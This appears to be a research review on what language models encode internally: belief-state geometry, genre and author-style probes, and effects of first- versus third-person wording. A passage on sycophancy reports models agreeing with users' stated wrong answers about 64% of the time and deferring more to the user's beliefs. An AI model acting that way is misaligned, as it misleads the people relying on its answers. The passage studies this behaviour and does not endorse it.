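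Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict the next letter. It never received any information about the hidden states. They then ran it on every possible sequence, recorded the activations a at the final layer, calculated the exact belief b, and fitted a linear regression:

b ≈ Wa + c

W is a 3 × 64 table of weights, and c contains one constant for each state. A plot of the regression's output in the triangle showed the predicted fractal, slightly blurred.

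A regression with this many weights might produce an attractive pattern from almost anything, so the paper reports several checks. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. A regression fitted to only 20% of the data had about the same error on the remaining 80%. A regression fitted to shuffled beliefs, with each sequence assigned the belief of another, put every point near the centre of the triangle.

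### Information beyond the next token

This result has a simpler explanation for Mess3. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the A-state, and the same holds for B and C. The next-letter probabilities therefore determine the belief, so a network that predicts well must contain this information in some form, whether or not it tracks hidden states.

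A second process separates belief states from next-bit probabilities. It repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before either the first or the second bit of a cycle, but the bits after it follow different patterns, so an ideal predictor has to distinguish the two positions. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-bit probabilities.

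Shai and colleagues used a regression to recover these belief states from the activations, then measured the distances between them. The distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the measured distances (R² = 0.95), while the distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%. So the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. Training on the next token can produce this because the distinctions matter for predicting later tokens.

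The pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all layers, not in any single layer. This fits the explanation, since the last layer only has to predict the next bit, and later positions can get the other information from earlier layers.

A simple regression would not find the beliefs in every transformer that solves this task. Shai and colleagues mention one with hand-picked weights that does not encode them linearly. They did not test whether their networks use the encoded beliefs to make the next update.

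### How attention approximates the update

The update rule works step by step, so the belief after the tenth letter depends on the belief after the ninth. An attention layer instead processes all positions in parallel, and at each one it adds up separate contributions from the earlier tokens. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) used one-layer transformers and many versions of Mess3 to work out how this restriction affects the beliefs.

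Their formula for the best that attention can do starts from the belief before any letters, π, and adds a separate correction for each letter:

approximate belief = π + Σ [P(current state | letter at position s) − π], summed over all positions s

Each correction is the shift that a letter would cause if it were the only one known. The correction is smaller the further back the letter is, because the state may have changed since then. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the correction from a letter n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. In one of their versions, x is 0.15, so a correction loses 45% of its size at every step, and each state emits its own letter with probability 0.6. The table compares the two calculations for this version.

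| Letters so far | Exact belief in the A-state | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| A, A, A | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| A very long run of A | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum overshoots because it adds each correction at full strength, while the exact rule changes a belief less when the belief is already close to certainty. Shai and colleagues used a version with clearer letters, in which the sum after two As would be 1.29, which is not a valid probability.

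The trained networks matched this account closely. The attention weights depended mainly on distance and hardly at all on the letters, and they fell by the predicted factor at each step. The contributions from the three letters pointed towards the three corners of a triangle. Directly after attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections and looked clearly different from the exact fractal. The match was best when each state emitted its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The feed-forward part of the network then stretched and compressed this pattern into nearly the exact one. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for this last step.

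The theory also predicts when the method should fail. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a letter one step back is evidence against its own state and a letter two steps back is evidence for it. A single attention head can't produce these alternating signs because it has only one set of attention weights, which can't be negative. As predicted, networks with one head got the beliefs wrong in this case. Networks with two heads got them right by having the heads contribute in opposite directions. Predicting this failure in advance is more convincing evidence for the theory than finding the fractal, which researchers were already looking for.

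### Planting a hidden state in readable text

All of these networks are tiny, and the experimenters designed the processes that generated the training data. The process behind English text is unknown, so nobody can calculate the correct belief after a page of a novel. That belief would also be too large to store in full, because real text has far more possible hidden states than a residual stream has dimensions. A network could save space by keeping separate beliefs about independent parts of the context. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports this in small transformers trained on five hidden processes at once.

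Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided the first problem by adding a known hidden state to otherwise ordinary text. Jerpelea used the language model Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents, steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions in its activations. The directions were arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. Because Gemma's token probabilities under each direction were available, Jerpelea could use the update rule to compute the exact belief at every token.

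Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A linear probe on its activations predicted the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was the true one for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the exact belief and 12.5% for random guessing. This is a good result for a signal that contributes only about a tenth of a bit per token.

However, much of the score does not depend on knowing how the state moves. A second transformer, trained on text in which the active direction jumped at random to any of the other seven, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents. It could recognise the current direction from the recent words, and knowledge of the ring added only a little to that. The two transformers scored the same before the first change of direction in each document, when knowing the ring does not help.

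The first transformer's average activations for the eight states, taken only from the text before the first change, are better evidence that it had learned the ring. Jerpelea tested how well these averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders, and the true order fitted best. For the second transformer, and for one trained on unsteered text, the true order ranked near the middle. Jerpelea tried only one set of directions and did not intervene on the activations, so it is not known whether the transformer uses the ring when it predicts.

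### Tests in large language models

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) prompted an existing language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right mean and spread. When the researchers varied the distribution's mean, the model's activations moved along a smooth curve, so a probe that could tell two neighbouring means apart worked less and less well for means further away.

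They also changed the source partway through. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest a mean of 700. An observer certain the source never changes would average all the numbers, and 100 numbers after the switch would estimate the mean at only 336. Llama's predicted mean moved to 700 much faster. Its predicted spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, which is reasonable when it is unclear what has happened. When the source switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to the later switches. This agrees with the coin experiments of Gupta and colleagues, in which language models also discounted old evidence.

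*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao et al., 2026) came closest to repeating the Mess3 experiment in large language models. It tested 12 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The language models had to learn each process from the prompt, and in most cases their predictions approached the ideal ones as the sequence grew. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered the exact beliefs almost perfectly from the second layer onwards, and for a three-state process the recovered beliefs formed a noisy version of the expected fractal.

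Dai and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by replacing the activations at one position with those from a different sequence. In later layers, this changed the prediction as expected. In the first three layers it did not, at least for processes with slowly changing states and noisy symbols, even though the probe already scored well there. In OLMo-2-1B, another language model, the probe scored well, but the replacement did not have the expected effect in any layer.

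The replacements worked best when they targeted a prediction from a weighted combination of the last few symbols, a simpler quantity than the exact belief. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models only approximate the ideal step-by-step update, using a short window of symbols. The weights come from the whole prompt, so on this account the models use the whole prompt to estimate the fixed process and the most recent symbols to estimate its current state.

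Some probes could also succeed because the network keeps a record of the last few letters. In the Mess3 version from the table of corrections, a letter five steps back has only 5% of the influence of the latest one. The last few letters therefore almost determine the exact belief, and a probe might reconstruct it from a network that only records them. A record of recent text would not be enough for a fixed source such as an author, because the first paragraph can reveal as much about the author as the last.

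With ordinary prose, researchers can track a model's beliefs but have no correct values to compare them with. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence of a short story and prompted it for ratings, from 0 to 10, of how happy, sad or frightening the story was and how well various genres fitted it. The ratings followed the plot. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered after a rescue. Linear probes on activations from the story alone, without the rating questions, predicted the ratings with a typical error of about one point. Steering the activations also changed the ratings. These ratings are not quite beliefs about a source, because a story can be both very sad and very frightening, while the probabilities of competing sources must add up to 1.

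## How language models encode genre and literary style

Genre here means a kind of text, such as a news report or a mystery novel, while register is the language typical of a situation of use. News reports, for example, usually have past-tense verbs and attributed quotations, while conversation has contractions and unfinished sentences. People can often agree on a text's genre, so researchers can train probes on labelled texts, even though nobody can calculate the correct probability of each genre for a real text.

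### A genre probe from start to finish

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, looked for genre in the activations of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They wrote 68 prompts and had the chat version of Mistral-7B expand the set to 669, then generate a text of up to 500 tokens for each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo split these texts into chunks, most of them a paragraph long, and labelled each chunk as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People reviewed the labels and removed the chunks that GPT-4 Turbo had mislabelled.

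The second dataset was CORE, an existing collection of web texts labeled by register. The researchers merged its fine-grained labels into eight: news report, informational, opinion, sports report, personal blog, persuasion, discussion and instructional.

One study ran each text through Mistral-7B and averaged the activations at each layer over the tokens, which gave one vector per text for each layer. It then trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%.

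Their measure of success was macro F1. For each category, precision is the share of the texts assigned to it that really belong there, and recall is the share of its texts that the classifier found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. This matters for CORE, where 30% of the texts are news reports and fewer than 1% are instructional. A classifier that labeled every text a news report would be right 30% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.46 for news reports and 0 for the other seven categories, so its macro F1 would be 0.06.

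The best probes reached a macro F1 of 0.98 on the synthetic text and 0.71 on CORE. Scores were generally higher in deeper layers of the network.

As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the procedure with a version of Mistral-7B whose parameters were all random. Different words still produce different activations in an untrained network, so the average over a text roughly reflects which words the text contains, and a probe can make some use of that. With both datasets, the probes did better on the trained model than on the random one, so training had made the categories easier to read from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's control, by contrast, kept the trained network and randomised the labels.

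### Topic as a shortcut

The 0.98 score comes from unusually easy texts. A model from the same family as the probed model wrote them in response to prompts designed to produce particular categories, so most are probably typical examples. One story opens with "Once upon a time", and code is recognisable from its punctuation alone. The paper also doesn't specify whether chunks of the same text could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test even easier. The score on CORE is a better guide to how well the method works on ordinary writing.

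Topic and genre are confounded in both datasets. A probe that detected only words for players and matches would identify most sports reports. The random-weight control does not rule this out. A trained model produces similar activations for related words, so a probe trained on pages about strikers and penalties might also identify a page about wickets and innings. With random weights, it could do so only if the cricket words were in its training data. Information about topic could therefore raise the score well above the control even if the model had no representation of genre.

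A cleaner test would hold the topic fixed, for instance by comparing a news report, a blog post and an opinion column about the same match. Topic is still useful evidence of genre. A mystery novel normally involves a crime, and a model that has to predict the next word should use that cue. It is still unclear how much these models encode about genre beyond its usual subject matter.

### Literary style in short excerpts

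Novels allow a closer look at style, because two novels from similar periods can be written very differently. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* into excerpts of equal length, typically between 8 and 128 tokens. They ran each excerpt through Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer base model, and kept only the last token's activations, to which attention adds information from earlier tokens layer by layer.

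The researchers fitted a linear classifier to 70% of the excerpts and tested it on the rest. With very short excerpts or early layers, it barely distinguished the novels. With longer excerpts and deeper layers, its accuracy rose above 90%. Three other small base models gave similar results.

Sarfati and colleagues argue that this separation doesn't simply reflect a typical next word for each novel, because they cut the text at arbitrary points. One excerpt from *Silas Marner* ends after "their", another after a comma and a third partway through a word. The most likely next tokens therefore vary widely within each novel, yet excerpts from the same novel still fall on the same side of the boundary. The argument is reasonable but indirect, and a direct test would compare only excerpts from the two novels that lead to the same prediction.

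A larger probe, with three hidden layers, assigned 128-token excerpts to 13 books with 75% accuracy, compared with about 8% for random guessing. When it was wrong, it tended to choose another book by the same author:

| Author | Confused with the author's other books | Confused with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|
| Melville | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Austen | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Hawthorne | 45.6% | 3.3% |
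| Woolf | 44.8% | 2.1% |

Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations encode an author's style. The differences between authors suggest that subject matter plays a large part too. Austen's three novels are all about courtship and marriage, and the probe often confused them. It seldom confused Melville's two, one set on a whaling ship and the other on land. But it mistook Melville's books for each other more often than for all the other authors' books combined, which is hard to explain by topic.

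Two further experiments suggest that the probes detect content. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in each excerpt, a linear probe still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy, so vocabulary alone is enough. That vocabulary includes character names, which can appear in both the training and the test excerpts because these come from the same books. In the other experiment, a probe trained to distinguish Flaubert from Hugo in French scored 79% on the French texts and 82% on English translations of the same novels. A translation replaces the author's words and much of the grammar but keeps the plot, the setting and most of the names. Accuracy was only 63 to 65% on pairs that included Zola.

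A control with two OpenAI models isolates style better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each wrote fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six themes, including guilt, sailing and marriage. A linear probe on Llama's activations could still distinguish their texts. Since the themes were the same, the probe must have relied on differences in how the two models write, or in details such as the names each tends to invent.

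### Which cues reveal genre

Testing a classifier on books left out of its training data removes many of these shortcuts. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, did this with single sentences of 20 to 50 words. They fine-tuned (further trained) several language models to identify either a sentence's author, from 27 candidates, or its genre, from fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. They kept one novel for each author and each genre out of the training data. Unlike a probe, fine-tuning changes the model, so the results show what a model can learn to recognise rather than what it already encodes.

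The two best models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, identified the right genre for more than 70% of the test sentences and the right author for more than 50%. On the withheld novels, their accuracy fell to roughly 50% for genre and 24% for authorship, which is still about two and a half times chance for genre and six and a half times chance for authorship. Some of what they had learned therefore applied only to particular books. The genre figure for withheld novels comes from only five books, one for each genre.

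Hicke and Mimno also tested the same two models before fine-tuning. Given a list of genres, Llama-3 8B picked the right one for 57% of the sentences and Flan-T5 XL for 44%. Memorisation of the books could explain part of Llama's score, because the model also identified the author of 42% of these sentences. Flan-T5 XL identified the author of only 0.2%, so it probably relied on more general knowledge of the genres.

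To find out which cues mattered, the researchers reran the fine-tuned models on altered sentences from the withheld novels. Removing capital letters or punctuation made authors slightly harder to identify but had almost no effect on identifying genre. This makes sense, because punctuation is a personal habit and each genre includes many authors. Masking proper nouns lowered accuracy by an average of 9% for Llama-3 8B and 4% for Flan-T5 XL, so names helped but were not essential.

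Masking stop words (very common words such as "the", "of" and "she") had a much larger effect. Masking the same number of randomly chosen words lowered accuracy even further, by about 8% for Llama-3 8B and 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL. Rarer words, which carry most of the topic, were therefore at least as useful as stop words. Earlier research on authorship had instead treated stop words as the best evidence of style because they depend little on topic. Among the stop words, pronouns mattered most for Flan-T5 XL in both tasks.

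Shuffling the words also greatly reduced performance, and Flan-T5 XL fell below a simple classifier that only counts words. Hicke and Mimno gave the shuffled sentences to models that had learned from normal ones, and found that those models had come to depend on word order. Sarfati and colleagues obtained 97% with shuffled excerpts, but they seem to have fitted their probe to shuffled text, so their experiment tested something different: whether word order was necessary at all. They found that it was not. Part of the drop in Hicke and Mimno's experiment may also have occurred because shuffled sentences are unusual input and don't resemble any particular genre.

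Hicke and Mimno suggest that genre depends more on broad topical trends, and authorship more on fine details of language. Science fiction was the easiest or second-easiest genre to identify for every model except Llama-3 8B, perhaps because words for spacecraft are rare in the other genres. Old-fashioned language may also help models identify genre, since the 30 novels date from 1726 to 2003 and some genres were more popular at certain times.

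### Nationality in academic prose

The simplest way to avoid confusing topic with style is to use the same topics in every category. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) did this with introductions to research articles in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*. They wrote 45 prompts, mostly about language teaching and academic practice in engineering education, and combined each with six descriptions of the writer, three British and three Chinese. Gemma 3 4B, a post-trained model from Google, wrote an introduction for each of the 270 combinations, so each topic occurred equally often with both nationalities.

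Researchers averaged a language model's activations over the tokens of each generated text and trained a linear probe to predict the writer's nationality. At layer 18, the probe was 96.8% accurate in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a different part of the data for testing. It made no mistakes on 54 further texts. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 50%. The probe also worked across most changes of prompt, scoring above 84% in five of the six combinations when trained on one of three groups of prompts and tested on another.

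A second classifier used only the words and word pairs in the generated texts and scored 37%, which is worse than guessing, probably because of the matched design. Setting aside one British text for testing leaves three Chinese texts and two British ones on the same topic, so the texts most similar to it tend to have the wrong nationality label.

Nationality was therefore easy to read from the activations, though hard to read from the words. But the prompts stated it outright, so the model did not have to infer it. The probe may have detected little more than information that attention had copied from the word "British" or "Chinese" in the prompt.

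Jackson and colleagues found no significant differences between the complete texts from the British and Chinese conditions in sentence structure, passive verbs or cautious wording. About 6.6% of sentences in the British condition contained a hedge such as "perhaps", compared with 8.3% in the Chinese condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the positions where the probe's signal was strongest, hedges were somewhat more common in the British condition, and modifiers placed before a noun were more common in the Chinese one. However, these positions are not a fair sample of the text because they were selected using the probe. Jackson and colleagues did not change the activations, and their results do not show whether the encoded nationality affected the writing at all.

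### Does generated text fit its genre?

To check whether a model writes in the right register, researchers need to describe registers in terms a program can compute. Many use the work of the linguist Douglas Biber, who in 1988 described how 67 features of grammar and vocabulary vary together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are common in fiction and rare in legal contracts. They belong to one of the six dimensions Biber identified, which runs from narrative to non-narrative text.

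Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to test 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a varied collection of contemporary British English and compared its continuation with the rest of the original. For each dimension, they calculated

shift = average of (original continuation − model's continuation) / standard error of the change within human texts

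The denominator is there because human texts also change as they go on. In this collection, the second parts were on average less conversational and more informational than the first parts. Each model's overall score is the square root of the sum of the six squared shifts, and a lower score means a closer match.

The best model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, was about as close to the original continuations as the first parts of the human texts were. Models generally handled the narrative dimension well. They had much more trouble with the dimension that separates text tied to a situation, with words like "here" and "yesterday", from text that spells out what it refers to, and most models spelled out too much.

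In the same test in Czech, which used eight dimensions designed for that language, the best score was about as bad as the worst ones in English, and some models could not produce usable Czech. Genre fit therefore seems to depend heavily on how much text in a language the model was trained on. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the collections of generated text used in these tests, adds that the shifts vary between models and between genres, so there is no single "AI language".

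### Base and post-trained models

In English, base models usually matched the original style better than post-trained ones. Besides Llama 3.1, the old OpenAI base model davinci-002 did well, especially on explicit reference, where most others failed. Newer and larger models did not necessarily score better. One prompt came from a memoir about the writer's changing idea of hope. Llama continued in the same plain voice, while GPT-4.5, a post-trained model, wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope".

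The effect of post-training also varied with genre. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that continues text. On the first two dimensions, the chat version had shifted mainly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, and only a little in news and academic writing. The comparison is imperfect because the version that continues text had also had some post-training.

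Some of the difference between the base and post-trained models may come from the prompt. The base models received only the text, and continued it. The post-trained models tended to treat the text as a task, for example by summarising it or answering questions in it, so the researchers added an instruction to continue in the same style. The wording of the instruction also affected style. When the researchers replaced their short instruction with the long one that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5's style moved away from its usual one and towards that of GPT-4. The randomness setting used to pick tokens had no systematic effect.

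Reinhart and colleagues found a similar gap with a similar method, according to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). They had models continue 500-word passages by human writers. Post-trained models used present participial clauses, as in "she left, closing the door", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Text from the base versions of Llama was closer to human writing.

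*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases than language models do. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the larger collection of model-written text and 870 times in the large human one. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific prose with versions that models had rewritten. The human originals had more conjunctions and dates, partly because the models, when asked to improve a text, often removed references, which are typical of the genre.

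Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object to tests that ask a model to continue a text, because a 500-word prompt already contains the grammar of its register and a model can succeed by carrying on the same patterns. They instead described a situation, such as an online forum where members write stories from each other's prompts, and left the model to work out the appropriate language. Some of their prompts also included example texts from the same register. They tested seven post-trained models on five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, amateur fiction and BBC news.

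They compared whole collections of texts, using Biber's 67 features and a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among generated texts − 2 · average similarity between human and generated texts

Two collections with the same mix of features score close to zero. A model that wrote every news report the same way would score badly even if its average matched the human one, because real reports vary. As a baseline, the researchers measured the distance between random samples of human texts.

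All seven models differed from the human texts in every register. The closest model varied by register, and larger models were not consistently better. The experiment excluded base models because they tend not to follow instructions, so it cannot confirm their advantage.

The objection to continuation tests is reasonable, since a model can copy grammar from the text it continues. But these tests also make the model infer context that a description of the situation would largely state. An opening of only one or two sentences might test inference better, because it can imply a genre without supplying much grammar to copy.

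## How first-person and third-person wording changes a language model's output

The narrator of a mystery novel can be the detective, or someone who reveals the murderer's thoughts on the first page. A model that has inferred the genre must still infer who is telling the story and what that person can know.

### Person, narrator and knowledge

Grammatical person is the choice between "I", "you" and "she". It is separate from the narrator's identity and from the narrator's knowledge. Here is one scene told in three ways:

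- **A participant:** "I came back with the coffee as Marta was closing the drawer. She asked if I had found the sugar."
- **An outside observer:** "A man came back with two cups as the woman was closing a drawer. She said something to him."
- **An all-knowing narrator:** "Jonas came back with the coffee as Marta closed the drawer on his brother's letter. She asked if he had found the sugar."

Each version permits different continuations.

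| What the next sentence reports | Participant | Observer | All-knowing narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cups rattle as Jonas puts them down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas wonders what is in the drawer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marta is afraid that he saw the letter | No | No | Yes |

Jonas could still write that Marta looked afraid, or explain what she told him years later.

The pronouns do not determine the other two properties. The observer could write "From my window I saw a man come back with two cups", which is in the first person but gives no access to Jonas's thoughts. A novelist can also call Jonas "he" throughout and include only what Jonas knows, which is called limited third-person narration.

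A model can usually identify the grammatical person within a sentence or two, but it needs more text to infer the limits of a narrator's knowledge. Suppose an all-knowing narrator has a 10% chance of revealing Marta's thoughts in each sentence, while a narrator limited to Jonas's view never reveals them. The all-knowing narrator would still produce ten sentences without her thoughts with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so such a passage provides only 1.5 bits of evidence for the limited narrator. A single sentence that reports her fear as fact would rule out the limited narrator.

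### Ambiguous social situations

Most experiments on grammatical person use short requests for advice or ratings rather than stories. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 prompts about situations with several plausible explanations, set in early romances, friendships, workplaces, and relations between teachers and students. Half were in the first person. In one, a user said their supervisor had been cold in two meetings and asked, "Am I overthinking this?" The other half were in the third person. One described a student whose teacher had become distant and ended, "What might be going on?"

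GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt once, which gave 36 responses to each kind of wording. One researcher classified the responses, and each could fall into several categories.

| Response | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the narrative and made it firmer | 13 (36%) | 7 (19%) |
| Replaced it with a different, equally confident reading | 3 (8%) | 6 (17%) |
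| Hedged but still favoured one reading | 33 (92%) | 30 (83%) |
| Gave advice that assumed one reading | 32 (89%) | 31 (86%) |

Only 9 of the 72 responses left the situation open.

The sample is too small to establish the difference in the first row. By Fisher's exact test, a gap of 13 to 7 or larger would arise by chance almost one time in five if the wording had no effect. The responses are also not fully independent, since three models answered the same prompts. The gap comes entirely from two of the four settings, teachers and friendships, where the models sided with 7 of 18 first-person accounts and none of the 18 third-person ones. For romances and workplaces combined, they sided with 6 first-person accounts and 7 third-person ones.

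The first-person and third-person prompts were similar, but they differed in the question as well as the narrator. "Am I overthinking this?" offers the model an interpretation to accept or reject, while "What might be going on?" does not. Some of the difference in output may therefore come from the question.

### Is "I" the narrator or the user?

In a conversation with an assistant, "I" outside quotation marks normally means the user. A model may therefore side with a first-person account out of deference to the user, without inferring anything about a narrator's limited view. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explicitly uses first-person prompts to represent a user consulting an assistant. In these prompts, the speaker has tasted someone's cake and asks what to say about it.

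Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, suggests that models defer more to opinions worded in the first person. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions together with an opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B". The opinion was always wrong, but the models chose the same answer 63.7% of the time on average. Agreement was consistently higher with "I believe" than with "They believe", by 13.6% on average. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that first-person wording also amplified sycophancy in another controlled experiment.

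The user's claimed expertise made little difference. Wang and colleagues had users describe themselves as beginners, intermediate or experts (for instance, a professor of computer science), and agreement changed by at most 4.4% in any model. The activations for the three levels largely overlapped. This may not hold in general, because *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which a source's authority did affect models' answers.

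"I believe" and "They believe" differ both in the pronoun and in who holds the belief. *BASIL* (2025) comes closer to isolating deference by comparing prompts with no stated belief, with a third party's belief and with the user's belief. The total shift in the model's answers then has two parts:

total shift = shift from a third party's belief + further shift when the belief is the user's

In a small test with Llama 3.2 3B, most of the effect came from attributing the belief to the user. That part was 0.59 when the prompt used "think" and 0.86 when it used "pretty sure", while the other part was −0.11 and 0.25. The user's belief was in the first person and the third party's was not, so the test did not separate the effect of the pronoun from the effect of the speaker.

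To separate them, an experiment would have to keep the events the same and combine both pronouns with both kinds of speaker:

| | The user is the person affected | Someone else is the person affected |
|---|---|---|
| First person | "My supervisor has been cold lately." | "A stranger posted this: 'My supervisor has been cold lately.'" |
| Third person | "Lee's supervisor has been cold lately. I am Lee." | "Lee's supervisor has been cold lately." |

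If a model sides with the person affected in both first-person prompts but in neither of the third-person prompts, it is responding to the first-person wording. If it sides with that person only when they are the user, it is deferring to the user. None of these studies tested all four combinations.

### Experiments in which "I" is not the user

Some experiments avoid the problem because their "first-person" prompts address the model as "you". For *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. For each dilemma they wrote 11 descriptions of a "Character A" with different values, 3,795 in total. One dilemma concerns plans for a Sikh temple in a quiet neighbourhood. In one of its descriptions, Character A puts safety and quiet first but also wants to avoid prejudice.

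The standard question asked whether an action would be acceptable "From Character A's perspective". The alternative began "Suppose you are Character A" and asked whether the action would be acceptable "to you". The model had to answer yes, no or ambiguous. The description determined the right answer, and human annotators agreed on it almost perfectly.

Models were significantly less accurate with "Suppose you are Character A". To find out why, Lee and colleagues measured how far a description moved a model towards one value when it conflicted with another. On a scale where 0 means that the model always favours safety and 1 means that it always favours the competing value, the measure is

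steerability towards safety = (preference without a description − preference with it) / preference without a description

A model that moves from 0.6 to 0.15, for example, has covered three quarters of the distance to 0, so its steerability is 0.75. Steerability was higher with the third-person question for most pairs of values. One exception was steering towards safety and away from self-esteem, which worked better with "you". Lee and colleagues suggest that training had already given the models a strong preference for safety, and that the first-person question fits that preference. If so, "you" increases the influence of the assistant's own values, which compete with Character A's. Here the wording affects the role that the model adopts, and no narrator is involved.

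The same kind of change affects ratings of emotion. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) gave eight models 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions, and asked for ratings on 17 scales, such as how pleasant, fair or effortful the situation was. The researchers then replaced "Imagine you are a person who" with "Consider a person who". They measured each change by comparing pairs of ratings, one from each version:

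δ = P(first-person rating is higher) − P(third-person rating is higher)

Some models rated negative situations as less effortful, less unpleasant and less unfair when the wording was in the third person rather than the first. DeepSeek R1's ratings of effort in situations involving contempt had a δ of 0.77, which means that the first-person rating was higher in nearly nine out of ten pairs, ignoring ties. All 21 significant changes on the two effort scales were toward lower ratings with the third-person wording.

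The softening was concentrated in a few models. Of the 255 combinations of emotion and scale, 38 changed significantly in Muse Glimmer 30B, 10 each in DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4, one in Gemini 3.7 Flash and none in the other four models. Ratings of how well the person understood the situation changed inconsistently. In the third person, Phi-4 gave lower ratings for three emotions and Muse Glimmer gave higher ratings for seven. A model that reliably linked an outside view to limited knowledge might show a more regular pattern, although the question was about the person in the scenario, not the observer.

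The overall structure of the emotion concepts stayed largely the same in both versions. The study compared the average distance between the ratings of different emotions with the spread of ratings within one emotion. By this measure, the models separated emotions more sharply than people did in the first-person version, and slightly more sharply again in the third-person version. People rated only the first-person version, so the study cannot show whether their ratings would also soften with third-person wording.

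*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) comes closest to changing the narration without involving the user. The researchers used 6,050 short accounts by survey participants, such as "I felt sad when I received job rejections". In the prompt, they identified the "I" as a person from a particular social group, told the model to adopt a persona from the same group or another one, and asked it to rate the intensity of the emotion from 0 to 100. In one variant, they rewrote the accounts in the third person.

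For Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting the accounts in the third person lowered the average rating from 58.4 to 56.6 for prompts about race or ethnicity, from 54.3 to 50.2 for nationality and from 51.1 to 48.4 for religion. The model still predicted stronger emotions when the persona and the person in the account belonged to the same group, and this gap hardly changed. So the third person still lowers the ratings when "I" is clearly someone else, but only by two to four points. Rewriting an account may also change more than its pronouns, so even this small effect may not come from grammatical person alone.

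### Keeping a viewpoint consistent in long stories

A long story tests a model's grasp of viewpoint more directly, because the narration has to keep the same grammatical person and the same limits on what the narrator knows for thousands of words. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini to search the results for contradictions. One of their 19 types of error is "perspective confusion", such as a switch from "I" to "she" or from an all-knowing narrator to one with limited knowledge.

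The published rates count perspective confusion together with inconsistencies in tone and style. The table compares them with the rates of factual errors, such as a change in a character's appearance.

| Model | Viewpoint, tone and style errors per 10,000 words | Factual errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.003 | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.015 | 0.132 |
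| Qwen3-32B | 0.068 | 0.120 |
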